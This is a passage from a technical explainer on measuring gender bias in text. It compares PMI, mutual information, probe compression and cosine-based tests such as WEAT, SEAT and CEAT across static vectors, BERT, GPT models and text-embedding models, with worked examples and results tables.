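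The true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives, because the formula treats co-occurrences as independent and in real text they are not. One long biography can put *nurse* near *she* dozens of times, and a single *nurse* near both *she* and *her* counts twice.

WEAT-style significance tests shuffle or resample the gender words to test whether the result depends on which words stand for women and men. The PMI interval instead takes the word lists as given and accounts for chance variation in the text. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* reports that, of 50 first names used by both sexes, only one had a skip-gram score significantly different from zero in the shuffling test, while most had significant PMI scores.

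In the first version of the paper, Valentini and colleagues attributed a similar result for occupations to the short word lists. List length cannot be the whole explanation, because sixteen words can be split into two lists of eight in enough ways to allow a two-sided p-value as low as about 0.0002. The cosines with the individual gender words must also vary a good deal within each list. This variation is still a problem when the PMI score is significant, because another list of female words could give a different answer.

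### PMI and vectors against employment figures

The two versions of the paper also test whether counting gives a worse picture of the labour market than vectors do. For 44 American occupations, Valentini and colleagues correlated each score with the percentage of women in the job. They trained the vectors and counted the words on the same text, so the comparison is fairer than one between separate studies. These are the results from the revised version:

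| Text | Correlation | PMI | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Unweighted | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| English Wikipedia | Weighted by precision | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Film and television subtitles | Unweighted | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Film and television subtitles | Weighted by precision | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Weighting gives less influence to occupations with uncertain scores. The first version weighted only the PMI scores, which made PMI look better, at 0.79 against 0.71 for both kinds of vector. The revised version also estimates errors for the vector scores, by resampling the gender words, and skip-gram then reaches 0.78. No method is consistently best, and Valentini and colleagues claim only that the results are comparable.

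Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 with GloVe vectors trained on a far larger body of web text. With the same gender words and occupations, taken from a package built to replicate their study, GloVe trained on 1.2 billion words of Wikipedia reaches only 0.70. The difference in training text is a likely reason for the gap, though the training settings may also have differed.

If counting does as well as vectors, a historian or sociologist has little reason to prefer a vector-based score, whose units mean nothing. PMI is limited as a way to judge a computer system because it describes a text, and a hiring program that uses word vectors does not work from the counts. Valentini and colleagues expressly leave bias in models outside the scope of their paper.

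### Rare words and normalised PMI

PMI has no fixed maximum. When two words occur only together, it equals minus the log of their probability, and so it is higher for rarer words. Two words that each make up a thousandth of the observations and always coincide have a PMI of 6.9. For two that each make up a millionth, it is 13.8, though the association is equally perfect. Normalised PMI removes this difference by dividing by the highest value that a pair of that frequency could have:

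nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / (-log p(x, y))

The result is 1 for words that occur only together, 0 for independent words and close to -1 for words that almost never meet.

Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, applied these scores to labels for photographs. They used Open Images, a dataset with nearly 20,000 labels, including *man*, *woman* and *bike*. They treated each photograph's labels like the words of a short text and compared how strongly *bike* was associated with *woman* and with *man*. They wanted a score that would work equally well for *car* and for the much rarer label *Nissan Maxima*.

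The difference between two plain PMIs should meet that requirement, because the label's frequency cancels out. But a label applied to four photographs with women and one with a man gets the same score as a label applied to 4,000 photographs with women and 1,000 with men. Rare labels can therefore reach the top of a ranking by chance. Normalising shrinks the scores of rare pairs more than those of common ones. Aka and colleagues concluded that nPMI was the most useful of the scores they tried.

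A small drawback of normalizing PMI is that the two scores being compared have different denominators, so their difference is no longer the log of a simple ratio. If photographs of men are twice as common as photographs of women and a label is equally likely on both, the difference in PMI is zero, but the difference in nPMI usually is not.

The choice of score greatly affected the ranking. Aka and colleagues also tried the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, which measures how much two sets of photographs overlap. Only seven labels were among the hundred with the largest gender gaps under both that coefficient and PMI.

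### Mutual information over a whole list

PMI concerns one occupation and one gender. Mutual information is the average PMI over all combinations of the two, each weighted by how often it occurs:

I(gender; job) = sum of p(gender, job) × log₂ [p(gender, job) / (p(gender) p(job))]

Mutual information measures how much knowing the job reduces uncertainty about gender. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

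Suppose a list contains equal numbers of nurses and engineers, and 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers are women. Half the people on the list are then women, so each combination of job and gender would make up a quarter of the list if the two were unrelated.

| Combination | Share of cases | Share by chance | PMI in bits | Share × PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.678 | 0.271 |
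| Male nurse | 0.10 | 0.25 | -1.322 | -0.132 |
| Female engineer | 0.10 | 0.25 | -1.322 | -0.132 |
| Male engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.678 | 0.271 |

The last column adds up to 0.278 bits. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about the gender of a random person on the list, and learning the person's job removes a little over a quarter of it.

If 80% of engineers and 20% of nurses were women, the mutual information would still be 0.278 bits. The score has no direction, so it cannot distinguish a stereotype from its opposite. If both jobs were 20% female, the score would be zero even though both lean male, because knowing a person's job would add no information about their gender beyond the list's overall gender split. Garg's relative norm distance does detect such a lean.

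Mutual information, unlike WEAT's effect size, reflects how much the jobs differ in gender makeup. It falls to 0.007 bits when women are 55% of nurses and 45% of engineers.

Mutual information also depends on how common each job is. If nurses were a tenth of the people on the original list, the score would drop from 0.278 to 0.105 bits without any change in the gender balance of either job. Two companies can therefore have different scores even if each occupation has the same proportion of women at both.

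Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information, because chance differences in gender balance between jobs are counted as information. For a list of 1,000 people spread evenly over 100 jobs, with gender unrelated to occupation, the estimate would average about 0.07 bits, ten times the figure for the 55% and 45% example. Researchers need to subtract this error or compare their estimate with the one they get after randomly shuffling the gender labels.

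### How word vectors approximate PMI

Cosine and PMI scores are more closely related than their formulas suggest. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) showed that skip-gram vectors approximate a table of PMIs, although the training method never computes one.

Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, a word vector w for its appearances as the central word and a context vector c for its appearances as a neighbour. With k random words as false neighbours for each real pair, training adjusts the vectors so that the product w · c estimates the log odds that a pair is real. For any two words, the best value of the product is the log of the number of real pairs divided by the number of false ones. The expected number of false pairs is k times the number that would occur by chance, so

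w · c = log [real pairs / (k × pairs expected by chance)] = PMI(w, c) - log k

In the invented text, *nurse* had 80 real pairs with female words, compared with the 20 expected by chance. If *she* were the only female word and k were 5, the algorithm would draw about 100 false pairs. The best value for the product would be log(80/100) = -0.22, which is the PMI of 1.39 minus log 5.

The equation is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every product to take its best value independently. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words gives a PMI table with about 36 billion cells. Two 500-number vectors per word contain about 190 million numbers in total, far too few to reproduce the table. With k at 5, their skip-gram vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 36% at 500 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. Training penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily,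 so the vectors tend to reproduce the values for those pairs more accurately.

Subtracting the product for *he* from the product for *she* cancels log k and approximates the PMI bias score. WEAT, however, compares two word vectors and does not use the context vectors. The word vectors for *nurse* and *she* are similar if the two words have similar PMIs with the rest of the vocabulary, even if they do not occur near each other.

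Two words have a first-order association if they tend to occur together, and a second-order association if they share the same neighbours. PMI measures only first-order association, while cosines mix both kinds with longer chains of association. PMI with gendered words could therefore miss links such as the one Bolukbasi and colleagues found between *receptionist* and *softball*.

Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, examined which shared neighbours contribute to the cosine scores of occupations. The largest contributions to the female score of *nurse* came from words such as *midwife*, *matron* and *nursing*. For *captain*, they included *commanded* and *enlisted*. Some of these words have little to do with gender by definition, so Rekabsaz and colleagues argue that they contaminate a measure of how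 female or male a job seems. Whether they do depends on what the measure is for. A program that matches résumés by cosine will respond to *enlisted* as readily as to *he*, so anyone worried about that program would want the score to include *enlisted*.

PMI and vector scores sometimes differ in direction. In film and television subtitles, *evil* is more likely to appear near male words, as measured by PMI, but its vector score leans female. Valentini and colleagues could not trace the vector result to any particular use of the word. PMI scores are easier to trace but need more data. In Wikipedia, *nurture* had a statistically significant PMI score, but its rarer synonym *nourish* did not. Vectors can make up for missing examples because the two words have similar vectors, whereas a researcher using PMI has to add synonyms to the word list by hand.

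To try to combine the advantages of PMI and embeddings, Rekabsaz and colleagues multiplied skip-gram word vectors by the context vectors of gendered words, which gives a smoothed estimate of first-order association. For two sets of American occupations, one of 40 and one of 96, this score correlated at 0.61 and 0.70 with the share of women in each occupation. Cosines from the same vectors reached 0.57 and 0.65, and PMI from raw counts reached 0.51 and 0.62. With GloVe, the smoothed score was slightly worse than cosines on one set and slightly better on the other. With so few occupations, these differences are too small to establish that first-order scores describe employment better.

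A later study of word frequency found a clearer advantage for PMI. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) found that cosine scores vary with how common a word is. PMI scores show no clear dependence on frequency, but they lean slightly male throughout.

### Probes and compression

Researchers can count how often a word occurs with each gender in a text, but they cannot do this for contextual vectors, because the exact same vector almost never occurs twice. Instead, they train a probe, a small classifier that takes a vector and outputs a probability for each gender. They then estimate how much information the vectors contain about gender from how well the probe predicts it.

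Let H(G) be the uncertainty about gender before one sees the vector V, and H(G|V) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference between them. Nobody knows H(G|V), but the probe's cross-entropy on new examples puts a ceiling on it. Cross-entropy is the average of minus log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. No probe can do better on average than one that knew the true probabilities, so

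I(G; V) ≥ H(G) - cross-entropy

Suppose half of the people in a set of biographies are women. For each biography, a probe assigns one gender a probability of 80% and is right 80% of the time. Its cross-entropy is 0.722 bits, so the vectors contain at least 1 - 0.722 = 0.278 bits about gender, the same amount as the two-job list. They may contain much more, which a better probe would find.

A probe's accuracy can mislead because a large probe may memorise its training examples. Accuracy also does not measure how hard the gender information was to find. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) therefore uses compression, a score based on Voita and Titov's minimum description length method.

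In this method, two hypothetical people both have the vectors, but only one knows the genders and has to send them to the other. Without using the vectors, sending 1,000 balanced labels takes 1,000 bits. In the online version, the sender transmits a first batch at one bit per label, and both people train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions reduce the number of bits needed for the next batch, and both people retrain the probe on everything sent so far before each further batch. Compression is the number of bits needed without the vectors divided by the total needed with them.

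For example, suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 100 take 0.5 bits, the next 200 take 0.3 bits and the last 600 take 0.15 bits. The total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 90 = 300 bits, and the compression is 1,000/300, or 3.3. With another model's vectors, the two middle batches might need 0.9 and 0.7 bits per label and the last batch still 0.15, for a total of 420 bits and a compression of 2.4. Both probes end up equally good, but the second needed more examples to predict gender from its vectors. A compression near 1 means that the vectors saved almost no bits.

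### Extracting gender and being close to *woman*

High compression means that a probe can easily extract gender from the vectors, not that *nurse* is close to *woman*. Either can be true without the other. Suppose *she* is (4, 3, 0) and *he* is (3, 4, 0). Suppose also that the third number is 0.01 in the vector of every woman's biography and -0.01 in that of every man's, and that nothing else in these vectors is related to gender. The third number adds nothing to the dot products with *she* and *he*, so the cosines show no difference between women and men, but a probe that reads it classifies every biography correctly. Conversely, moving all occupation vectors towards *he* by the same amount brings them closer to *he* but makes it no easier for a probe to distinguish female from male occupations.

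Gender information that can be extracted from a model's representations is often harmless or necessary. A translator working on "She is an engineer" has to preserve the information that the engineer is a woman. A probe applied to that sentence mostly recovers the gender the sentence states, whereas a cosine score that places *engineer* near *man* measures the model's association between the job and gender.

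Orgad and colleagues report a cosine score and a compression score for the same RoBERTa models. The cosine score is CEAT, which adapts WEAT to contextual vectors. The compression score comes from a probe that predicts a person's gender from the vector of their biography.

| RoBERTa model | Compression | CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 5.61 | 0.12 |
| Pre-trained | 10.12 | 0.49 |
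| Fine-tuned to predict occupations | 4.12 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned with extra copies to balance women and men in each job | 8.52 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies without names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.23 |

The untrained model cannot have learned any stereotypes, yet its compression is higher than that of the model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This is probably because biographies contain names and pronouns, and even random weights pass some trace of them into the vector. Compression ranges from 1.70 to 8.52 across the three fine-tuned models, but their CEAT scores do not differ significantly. Orgad and colleagues suggest that cosine scores reflect more than gender, since a word like *lady* also conveys class and formality. The two scores were also computed on different texts, so they differ in more than method.

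They obtained a different pattern when the probe's task was closer to WEAT's. In sentences about people in various professions, they hid the pronoun and had the probe predict, from the profession word's vector, which gender is typical of that profession. They tested the probe on professions it had not seen. Pre-trained RoBERTa had a compression of 0.96, meaning its vectors gave no saving, even though its CEAT score of 0.49 was the highest of any model in the study. After fine-tuning on matching pronouns to people, compression rose to 1.98 and CEAT fell to 0.35. Fine-tuning therefore reduced bias as measured by CEAT but increased it as measured by compression.

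Orgad and colleagues favour compression because it tracked outcome gaps more closely than CEAT did in their experiments. Mutual information is also formally linked to decisions, since a system that relies only on vectors with no information about gender must select women and men at the same rate. A probe cannot show that vectors meet this condition, because its cross-entropy gives only a lower bound on the information about gender they contain. A low estimate may mean only that the probe was too weak to find the rest.

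## What the scores show in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT and convolutional networks

WEAT needs one vector for *nurse*, but a contextual model such as BERT computes a new one for every sentence. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* that scores based on the distance between two words do not apply to such models. Other researchers kept the cosine scores and looked for a suitable vector, which meant deciding what text to put around the word and which of the resulting numbers to use. Both decisions strongly affect the score.

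Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2022 and covers BERT, GPT, GPT-2 and ELMo, a contextual model from 2018 with an older design. The results therefore do not describe today's leading models.

### Neutral sentence templates

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, puts each WEAT word into sentences that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is Katie", "Katie is here" and "They are evil". Eight names in eight templates make 64 sentences. The model turns each sentence into one vector, and SEAT applies the WEAT formulas to these vectors as if they were word vectors. The researchers used the vector of a marker placed before the first word for BERT, the vector of the last word or word fragment for GPT, and an average over the sentence for ELMo.

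The scores were much lower than for static vectors. Averaging each sentence's GloVe vectors placed male names closer to career words and female names closer to family words, with an effect size of 1.74. The effect size was 0.35 for GPT and 0.08 for BERT, and neither was statistically significant. Even so, the paper warns against concluding that these models are unbiased, because SEAT can detect an association but not rule one out.

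Some results were also hard to believe. One test compares mathematics with the arts and another compares science with the arts, using lists of the same size, so they should give similar results. Both p-values were 10⁻⁵ for the GloVe sentences, but BERT's were 10⁻⁵ for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and GPT's were 0.89 for mathematics and 10⁻⁴ for science. The paper suggests that the templates may carry more meaning than they seem to, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of similarity in these models.

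A sentence vector also mixes the tested word with the rest of the sentence. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the sentence templates but used the vector of the word itself. Of the 93 combinations of test and model that gave a significant result with at least one of the two methods, only 35 did so with both, 34 with the word vector alone and 24 with the sentence vector alone.

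Part of the early confusion came from a programming error. Husse and Spitz (2022) found in *Mind Your Bias* that the original SEAT code retrieved the wrong vectors from ELMo, which were computed from a word's letters before the model uses context. Tan and Celis had built on the same code. After the correction, ELMo's score on the career and family test rose from -0.38 to 1.38, and it went from seeming the least biased model to being the most biased. BERT's score on that test also rose, from -0.34 to 1.05, although the error did not affect BERT. Husse and Spitz attribute such differences in BERT to cleaner templates and a different version of the model.

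### Sampling real sentences

SEAT uses template sentences, such as "The caress is here", that people rarely write. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced these templates with sentences that people had written. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) has four steps.

1. Collect sentences containing each test word from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014.
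2. Run the sentences through the model and keep the word's vector from each one.
3. Pick one of these vectors at random for every test word and compute the WEAT effect size.
4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times and combine the results.

Trying every combination would be impossible. Even with five words in each of the four lists and two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million.

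To combine the effect sizes, Guo and Caliskan use a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. It does not assume that all trials estimate the same effect. The combined effect size is a weighted average,

CES = (sum of vᵢ × dᵢ) / (sum of vᵢ), with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

where dᵢ is the effect size of sample i, Vᵢ is the uncertainty within that sample and σ² is the variance between samples. Suppose three samples give 1.2, 0.6 and 0, with Vᵢ of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and σ² is 0.2. The weights are 3.33, 3.33 and 1.67, and the combined effect size is 6/8.33 = 0.72. The plain average would be 0.6.

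The spread of the 10,000 results is also useful, because it shows how much the association depends on context. The p-value is less useful because, with so many samples, even a tiny average differs significantly from zero. The samples also reuse the same few dozen words, so they are not independent the way clinical trials are. When Husse and Spitz repeated CEAT on five models, every score, even one of -0.02 for GPT-2, was significant except those for gender in one model.

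A simpler approach is to average a word's vectors over many sentences into one static vector and then run WEAT as usual. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) did this in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Equivalents*. Averaging over more sentences improved the vectors' performance on standard tests of word similarity. Bias scores differed between models, and between layers of the same model, even when the training data were the same. But averaging hides the variation that CEAT measures and merges a word's different meanings.

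### Filling in a blank

BERT learned by predicting hidden words, so researchers can also ask which pronoun it would put in a blank and avoid cosines altogether. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, first hide the pronoun in a sentence such as "He is a programmer" and record the probability that BERT gives to *he*. They then hide *programmer* as well and record the probability again. The second figure is a baseline for how often BERT would choose *he* in such a sentence without knowing the job. The association is

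log (probability with the job visible / probability with the job hidden)

and the bias score is the association for *he* minus the association for *she*.

In an invented example, BERT gives *he* a probability of 0.60 and *she* 0.10 when *programmer* is visible, and 0.30 and 0.15 when it is hidden. The association is log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 for *he* and log(0.10/0.15) = -0.41 for *she*, so the bias score is 1.10. This equals log 3 because revealing *programmer* triples the ratio of *he* to *she*, from 2 to 6. The calculation closely resembles the difference between two PMIs, with the model's probabilities in place of word counts.

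Kurita and colleagues ran five of the WEAT tests on BERT, once with cosines and once with the probabilities BERT gives to words that could fill a blank. None of the cosine scores was significant at the 0.01 level, but all five fill-in scores were. On the career and family test, for example, the effect size was 0.50 with cosines and 1.13 with probabilities. They concluded that BERT has these biases and that WEAT is a poor way to find them.

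The comparison somewhat disadvantages the cosine test, because the word lists differed. For the cosine test, the researchers had to drop every target word missing from BERT's vocabulary. This left only five African-American names, and significance is hard to reach with short lists. For the fill-in test, they replaced the names with a few common words, such as *he*, *she*, *black* and *white*. The effect size for racial bias was still higher with cosines (1.00) than with probabilities (0.89). Husse and Spitz later found more significant results with cosines than with probabilities, and their fill-in scores changed considerably with the word lists. Their career and family score was 0.54 with the simplified lists and 1.00 with the full ones.

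Such fill-in scores also suit only models trained to fill blanks. GPT processes text from left to right, so it cannot use the word *programmer* to fill a blank that comes before it. *The SAME score* (2022) points out that cosines, by contrast, work for any model that produces vectors.

### Occupations in BERT and RoBERTa

Husse and Spitz applied three cosine methods to the same occupation test, which compares male and female names with stereotypically male and female jobs. They included OPT and BLOOM, two models from 2022 that predict the next word as GPT-2 does. These are the effect sizes:

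| Model | Template, sentence vector | Template, word vector | Reddit sentences (CEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| BERT | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | -0.02 |
| OPT | 1.29 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM | -0.29 | -0.09 | 0.00 |

All three methods detect the stereotype in BERT, as does the fill-in method, with a score of 0.95, but the measured strength differs between methods. BERT's word vectors separate the jobs well in templates but much less well in ordinary sentences, where the surrounding text also affects the vectors. Orgad and colleagues found a CEAT score of 0.49 for pre-trained RoBERTa, close to BERT's 0.40, although they used different texts.

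Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, tested whether BERT's associations match the workforce, which the preceding scores cannot show. They used 60 occupations from American labour statistics, made up of the 20 with the highest share of women, the 20 with the lowest and 20 that were close to balanced. They put each occupation into five templates with words such as *mother* and *brother* and computed Kurita's association. A positive number in the table means that the job makes the word more likely than it is at baseline.

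| Share of women in the job | Female words | Male words |
|---|---|---|
| 88 to 99% | 0.50 | -0.68 |
| 49 to 53% | -0.35 | 0.05 |
| 1 to 3% | -0.83 | 0.16 |

BERT's scores match the labour statistics for jobs held mostly by women and jobs held mostly by men. For jobs with equal numbers of each, male words score 0.40 higher than female words. Garg and colleagues found a similar lean towards men in historical word vectors. Rare job titles may explain part of the difference in BERT, since the balanced group includes terms such as *electrical assembler*, which lowered the probability of male as well as female words.

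The method failed in German. Female words had an average association of about 2.1 and male words about 1.4, regardless of the share of women in the job. German job titles usually have a masculine and a feminine form, and Bartl and colleagues used the form that matched the person in the sentence. A title like *Feuerwehrfrau* (female firefighter) already shows that the blank refers to a woman, so the score mostly measured grammatical gender.

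Kurita and colleagues had found a broader preference for *he* in BERT. Among job titles from the 1,000 highest-paid entries in a list of Maryland county employees, 88.5% were more strongly associated with *he* than with *she*. The study did not test low-paid jobs, so it does not show whether the association is stronger for well-paid ones. Because 80% of positive character traits and 79% of negative ones were also more strongly associated with *he*, most of the 88.5% probably reflects a preference for *he* in this kind of sentence.

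Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) also cover RoBERTa in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. They used 60 occupations in 51 sentences, such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer". For each occupation, they averaged log₂(probability of *he* / probability of *she*) over the sentences, then averaged the absolute values of these results over the occupations. A score of 0 means no preference in any occupation, and a score of 1 means that the model typically gives one pronoun twice the probability of the other.

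The base version of BERT scored 1.27, a ratio of 2.4 to 1, and the large version scored 1.98, or almost 4 to 1. For RoBERTa, the base version scored higher, at 1.64 compared with 0.79 for the large one. With *his* and *her* in place of *he* and *she*, the large version of RoBERTa scored higher, at 1.81 compared with 1.58. The large version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scored 0.25 for *he* and *she* but 2.26 for *his* and *her*. It is hard to tell from these figures which model is the most biased.

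The formula has no baseline, unlike Kurita's, so it cannot distinguish a general preference for one pronoun from stereotypes about particular jobs. A model scores 1 if it assigns *he* twice the probability of *she* for every job, but also if it does so for engineers and does the reverse for nurses. Some of the high scores for *his* and *her* may therefore reflect a general preference for *his*. One of the sentences also contains *his* after the blank, which reveals the answer.

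Hossain and colleagues also note that RoBERTa's vocabulary lacks many job titles, and that its tokenizer splits *engineer* into fragments. This rules out the reverse test, in which the model must fill a single blank with the whole job title. The splitting matters less when the title is visible, because RoBERTa learned from text split in the same way.

They then trained BERT further on news sentences and gender-swapped copies of them, and the base model's score for *he* and *she* fell from 1.27 to 0.08. The sentences contained the same pronouns and 60 occupations as the test, so the improvement may not extend to other words. The researchers checked that BERT could still classify film reviews, but did not test whether an application built on it would treat women and men more equally.

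Dev and colleagues measured bias with sentence pairs rather than cosines or fill-in-the-blank sentences. They trained models to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "The driver owns a cabinet" does not specify the driver's gender, so it neither implies nor rules out "The man owns a cabinet". A model using GloVe vectors nonetheless classified "The man owns a cabinet" as following from the first sentence and "The woman owns a cabinet" as contradicting it.

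Across more than two million such pairs, covering 164 occupations, models built on GloVe, ELMo and BERT all gave the correct neutral answer about 39 to 40% of the time. BERT was no better than static vectors on this test, although its cosine scores are much lower. Some of the wrong answers may be unrelated to gender, since the score also counts mistakes that a model makes equally for men and women.

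### GPT and GPT-2

For GPT models, the result depends even more on which vector the researcher uses. Tan and Celis ran their occupation test with the names and jobs on their own, with the word's vector from a template, and with the vector of the whole template sentence:

| Model | Word alone | Word in a template | Whole template |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| BERT large | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
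| GPT | -0.38 | 0.10 | 1.74 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | 0.46 | 0.43 | -0.27 |

GPT appears slightly anti-stereotypical in the first column, neutral in the second and close to the maximum of 2 in the third. Tan and Celis relate the second column to the training text. GPT was trained on a collection of books in which few sentences combine a pronoun with a stereotyped job, while BERT was trained partly on Wikipedia, in which far more do. That would explain why GPT scores lower than BERT in the second column, but GPT has the highest score of all on whole sentences.

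Tan and Celis tested for bias by gender, race, age and disability. Across all their tests, the share with a significant stereotypical result was 58% for GloVe, 48% for BERT base, 35% for GPT and 32% for the smaller version of GPT-2. Larger versions had fewer significant results than smaller ones, though Tan and Celis caution that they tried too few sizes to draw a firm conclusion. In every BERT and GPT model, race tests were significant more often than gender tests.

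Guo and Caliskan used CEAT to rank ELMo as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They suggested that bias falls as models make more use of context. Husse and Spitz added two newer models, OPT and BLOOM, which do not fit this pattern. On the occupation test, OPT resembles BERT and BLOOM resembles GPT-2, although OPT, BLOOM and GPT-2 all learned by predicting the next word. Husse and Spitz found no relation between bias scores and how strongly a model's vectors depend on context.

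GPT-2's scores vary between studies. Guo and Caliskan found a CEAT score of 0.34 for career and family, whereas Husse and Spitz found 0.03. Husse and Spitz call the differences between their results and the original ones minor and attribute them to random sampling. Sampling seems unlikely to explain a tenfold drop, since Guo and Caliskan report that repeated sampling gave similar scores.

Guo and Caliskan also tested groups that combine race and gender. In BERT, the contrast between European-American men and African-American women, measured with words stereotypical of each group, had an effect size of 0.98, compared with 0.41 for gender and careers and 0.31 for race and pleasantness. In GPT-2, the same contrast had an effect size of -0.19, so the finding does not hold for every model.

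### Text-embedding models

Text-embedding models turn a word or passage into a single vector, and many businesses now use them, mainly for search and matching. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, compared nine models then in use, from companies including OpenAI, Amazon and Cohere. They measured whether each of about 60 occupations was closer to *woman* or *man*, and to *girl* or *boy*.

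*Nurse* and *homemaker* generally leaned female across the models, and *manager* and *captain* leaned male, but results for many other jobs differed. BERT placed most occupations closer to the male words. OpenAI's model placed most of them closer to the female words, and Meta's Llama 2 placed all of them closer to the female words, including *construction worker*. *Sheriff* was among the most female jobs in a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but the version tested was made for Chinese text, which may explain some of its odd results in English.

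The choice of gender words also mattered. In Cohere's model, *accountant* and *lawyer* were closer to *girl* than to *boy* but closer to *man* than to *woman*. Two reasonable tests of whether the model associates lawyers with men would therefore give opposite results.

The size of the gaps also varied widely across models. The most female-leaning job had a gap of about 0.035 in a model from AI21, 0.15 in Amazon's and 0.20 in Cohere's. Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that some models are much more biased than others, but the gaps may not be comparable. A gap of 0.035 may be large in a model whose cosines all fall between 0.80 and 0.90, and small in one whose cosines range from 0 to 1.

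### Why cosines mislead in these models

In many contextual models, the cosines fall within a narrow range. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the similarity of randomly chosen words in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found that the vectors lie in a narrow cone. In the last layer of GPT-2, the layer CEAT uses, two random words have an average cosine of almost 1. The average would be close to zero if the vectors pointed in all directions equally.

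Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few dimensions with very large values, often only one to three out of hundreds, dominate cosine similarity in models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. These dimensions are generally not the ones that matter most for the model's predictions, so a cosine can depend almost entirely on values that have little effect on the model's output.

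A small example shows both problems. As before, let *she* be (4, 3) and *he* (3, 4), and let *nurse* be (5, 0). The table shows how the cosines of *nurse* with *she* and *he* change when each vector gets a third number unrelated to gender.

| Vectors | Cosine with *she* | Cosine with *he* |
|---|---|---|
| No third number | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Third number is 50 for every word | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Third number is 10 for *she*, 20 for *he* and *nurse* | 0.954 | 0.976 |
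| The previous row after standardisation | 0.731 | 0.615 |

In the second row, the gap between the cosines shrinks from 0.2 to 0.002 because the shared third number accounts for almost all of each vector's length. WEAT's effect size does not depend on the overall size of the gaps, so it would not change if all the vectors were equally long to begin with. It is therefore safer than raw cosines for comparing models.

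In the third row, *nurse* is closer to *he*, though its first two numbers are the same as before. The third number is large and differs between words, so it determines which pronoun is closer. Any other job with a third number of 20 would also be closer to *he*, including an *engineer* at (0, 5, 20). Something similar could explain why every occupation leans female in Llama 2. If *woman* shares more of the dominant dimensions with job titles than *man* does, all jobs will seem female. The order of the jobs would then be more informative than whether they lean female or male.

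Ethayarajh corrects for the crowding by subtracting the average cosine between random words from each similarity. This helps in judging whether a cosine of 0.95 is high, but it doesn't change WEAT scores, because WEAT subtracts one cosine from another and the correction cancels out.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each dimension's average over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a dimension from counting for more just because its numbers are bigger. In the example, suppose the first two dimensions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the third has an average of 15 and a standard deviation of 25. *She* becomes (0.8, 0.6, -0.2), *he* becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) and *nurse* becomes (1, 0, 0.2). *Nurse* is then closer to *she* than to *he* again, by 0.115.

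In real models, standardisation brought cosines closer to human judgements of how similar two words are. This is good evidence that the raw cosines obscured information contained in the vectors. It does not establish that standardised vectors would give correct bias scores, because there are no comparable human judgements to check those scores against. The SEAT and CEAT results for BERT and GPT-2 come from vectors without this correction, so a low score there may only mean that a few large dimensions dominated the cosines and masked the association. Fill-in scores avoid this problem because they do not use cosines.

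### Images and convolutional networks

A CNN that processes text, such as the hate-speech detector of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, can take static word vectors as input, and WEAT applies to those directly. A CNN for photographs has no words to test, so *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) replaced WEAT's word lists with sets of pictures. The model turns each picture into a vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

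Steed and Caliskan tested two models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of internet pictures, without its labels. SimCLR is a CNN that learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture, for example one cropped and one recoloured. iGPT is a transformer, like GPT, and learns to predict the next pixel as GPT predicts the next word. They replicated eight biases that psychologists had documented in people, including some about race and gender. Since both the CNN and the transformer learned such associations from the same pictures, the likely source is how people appear in online images.

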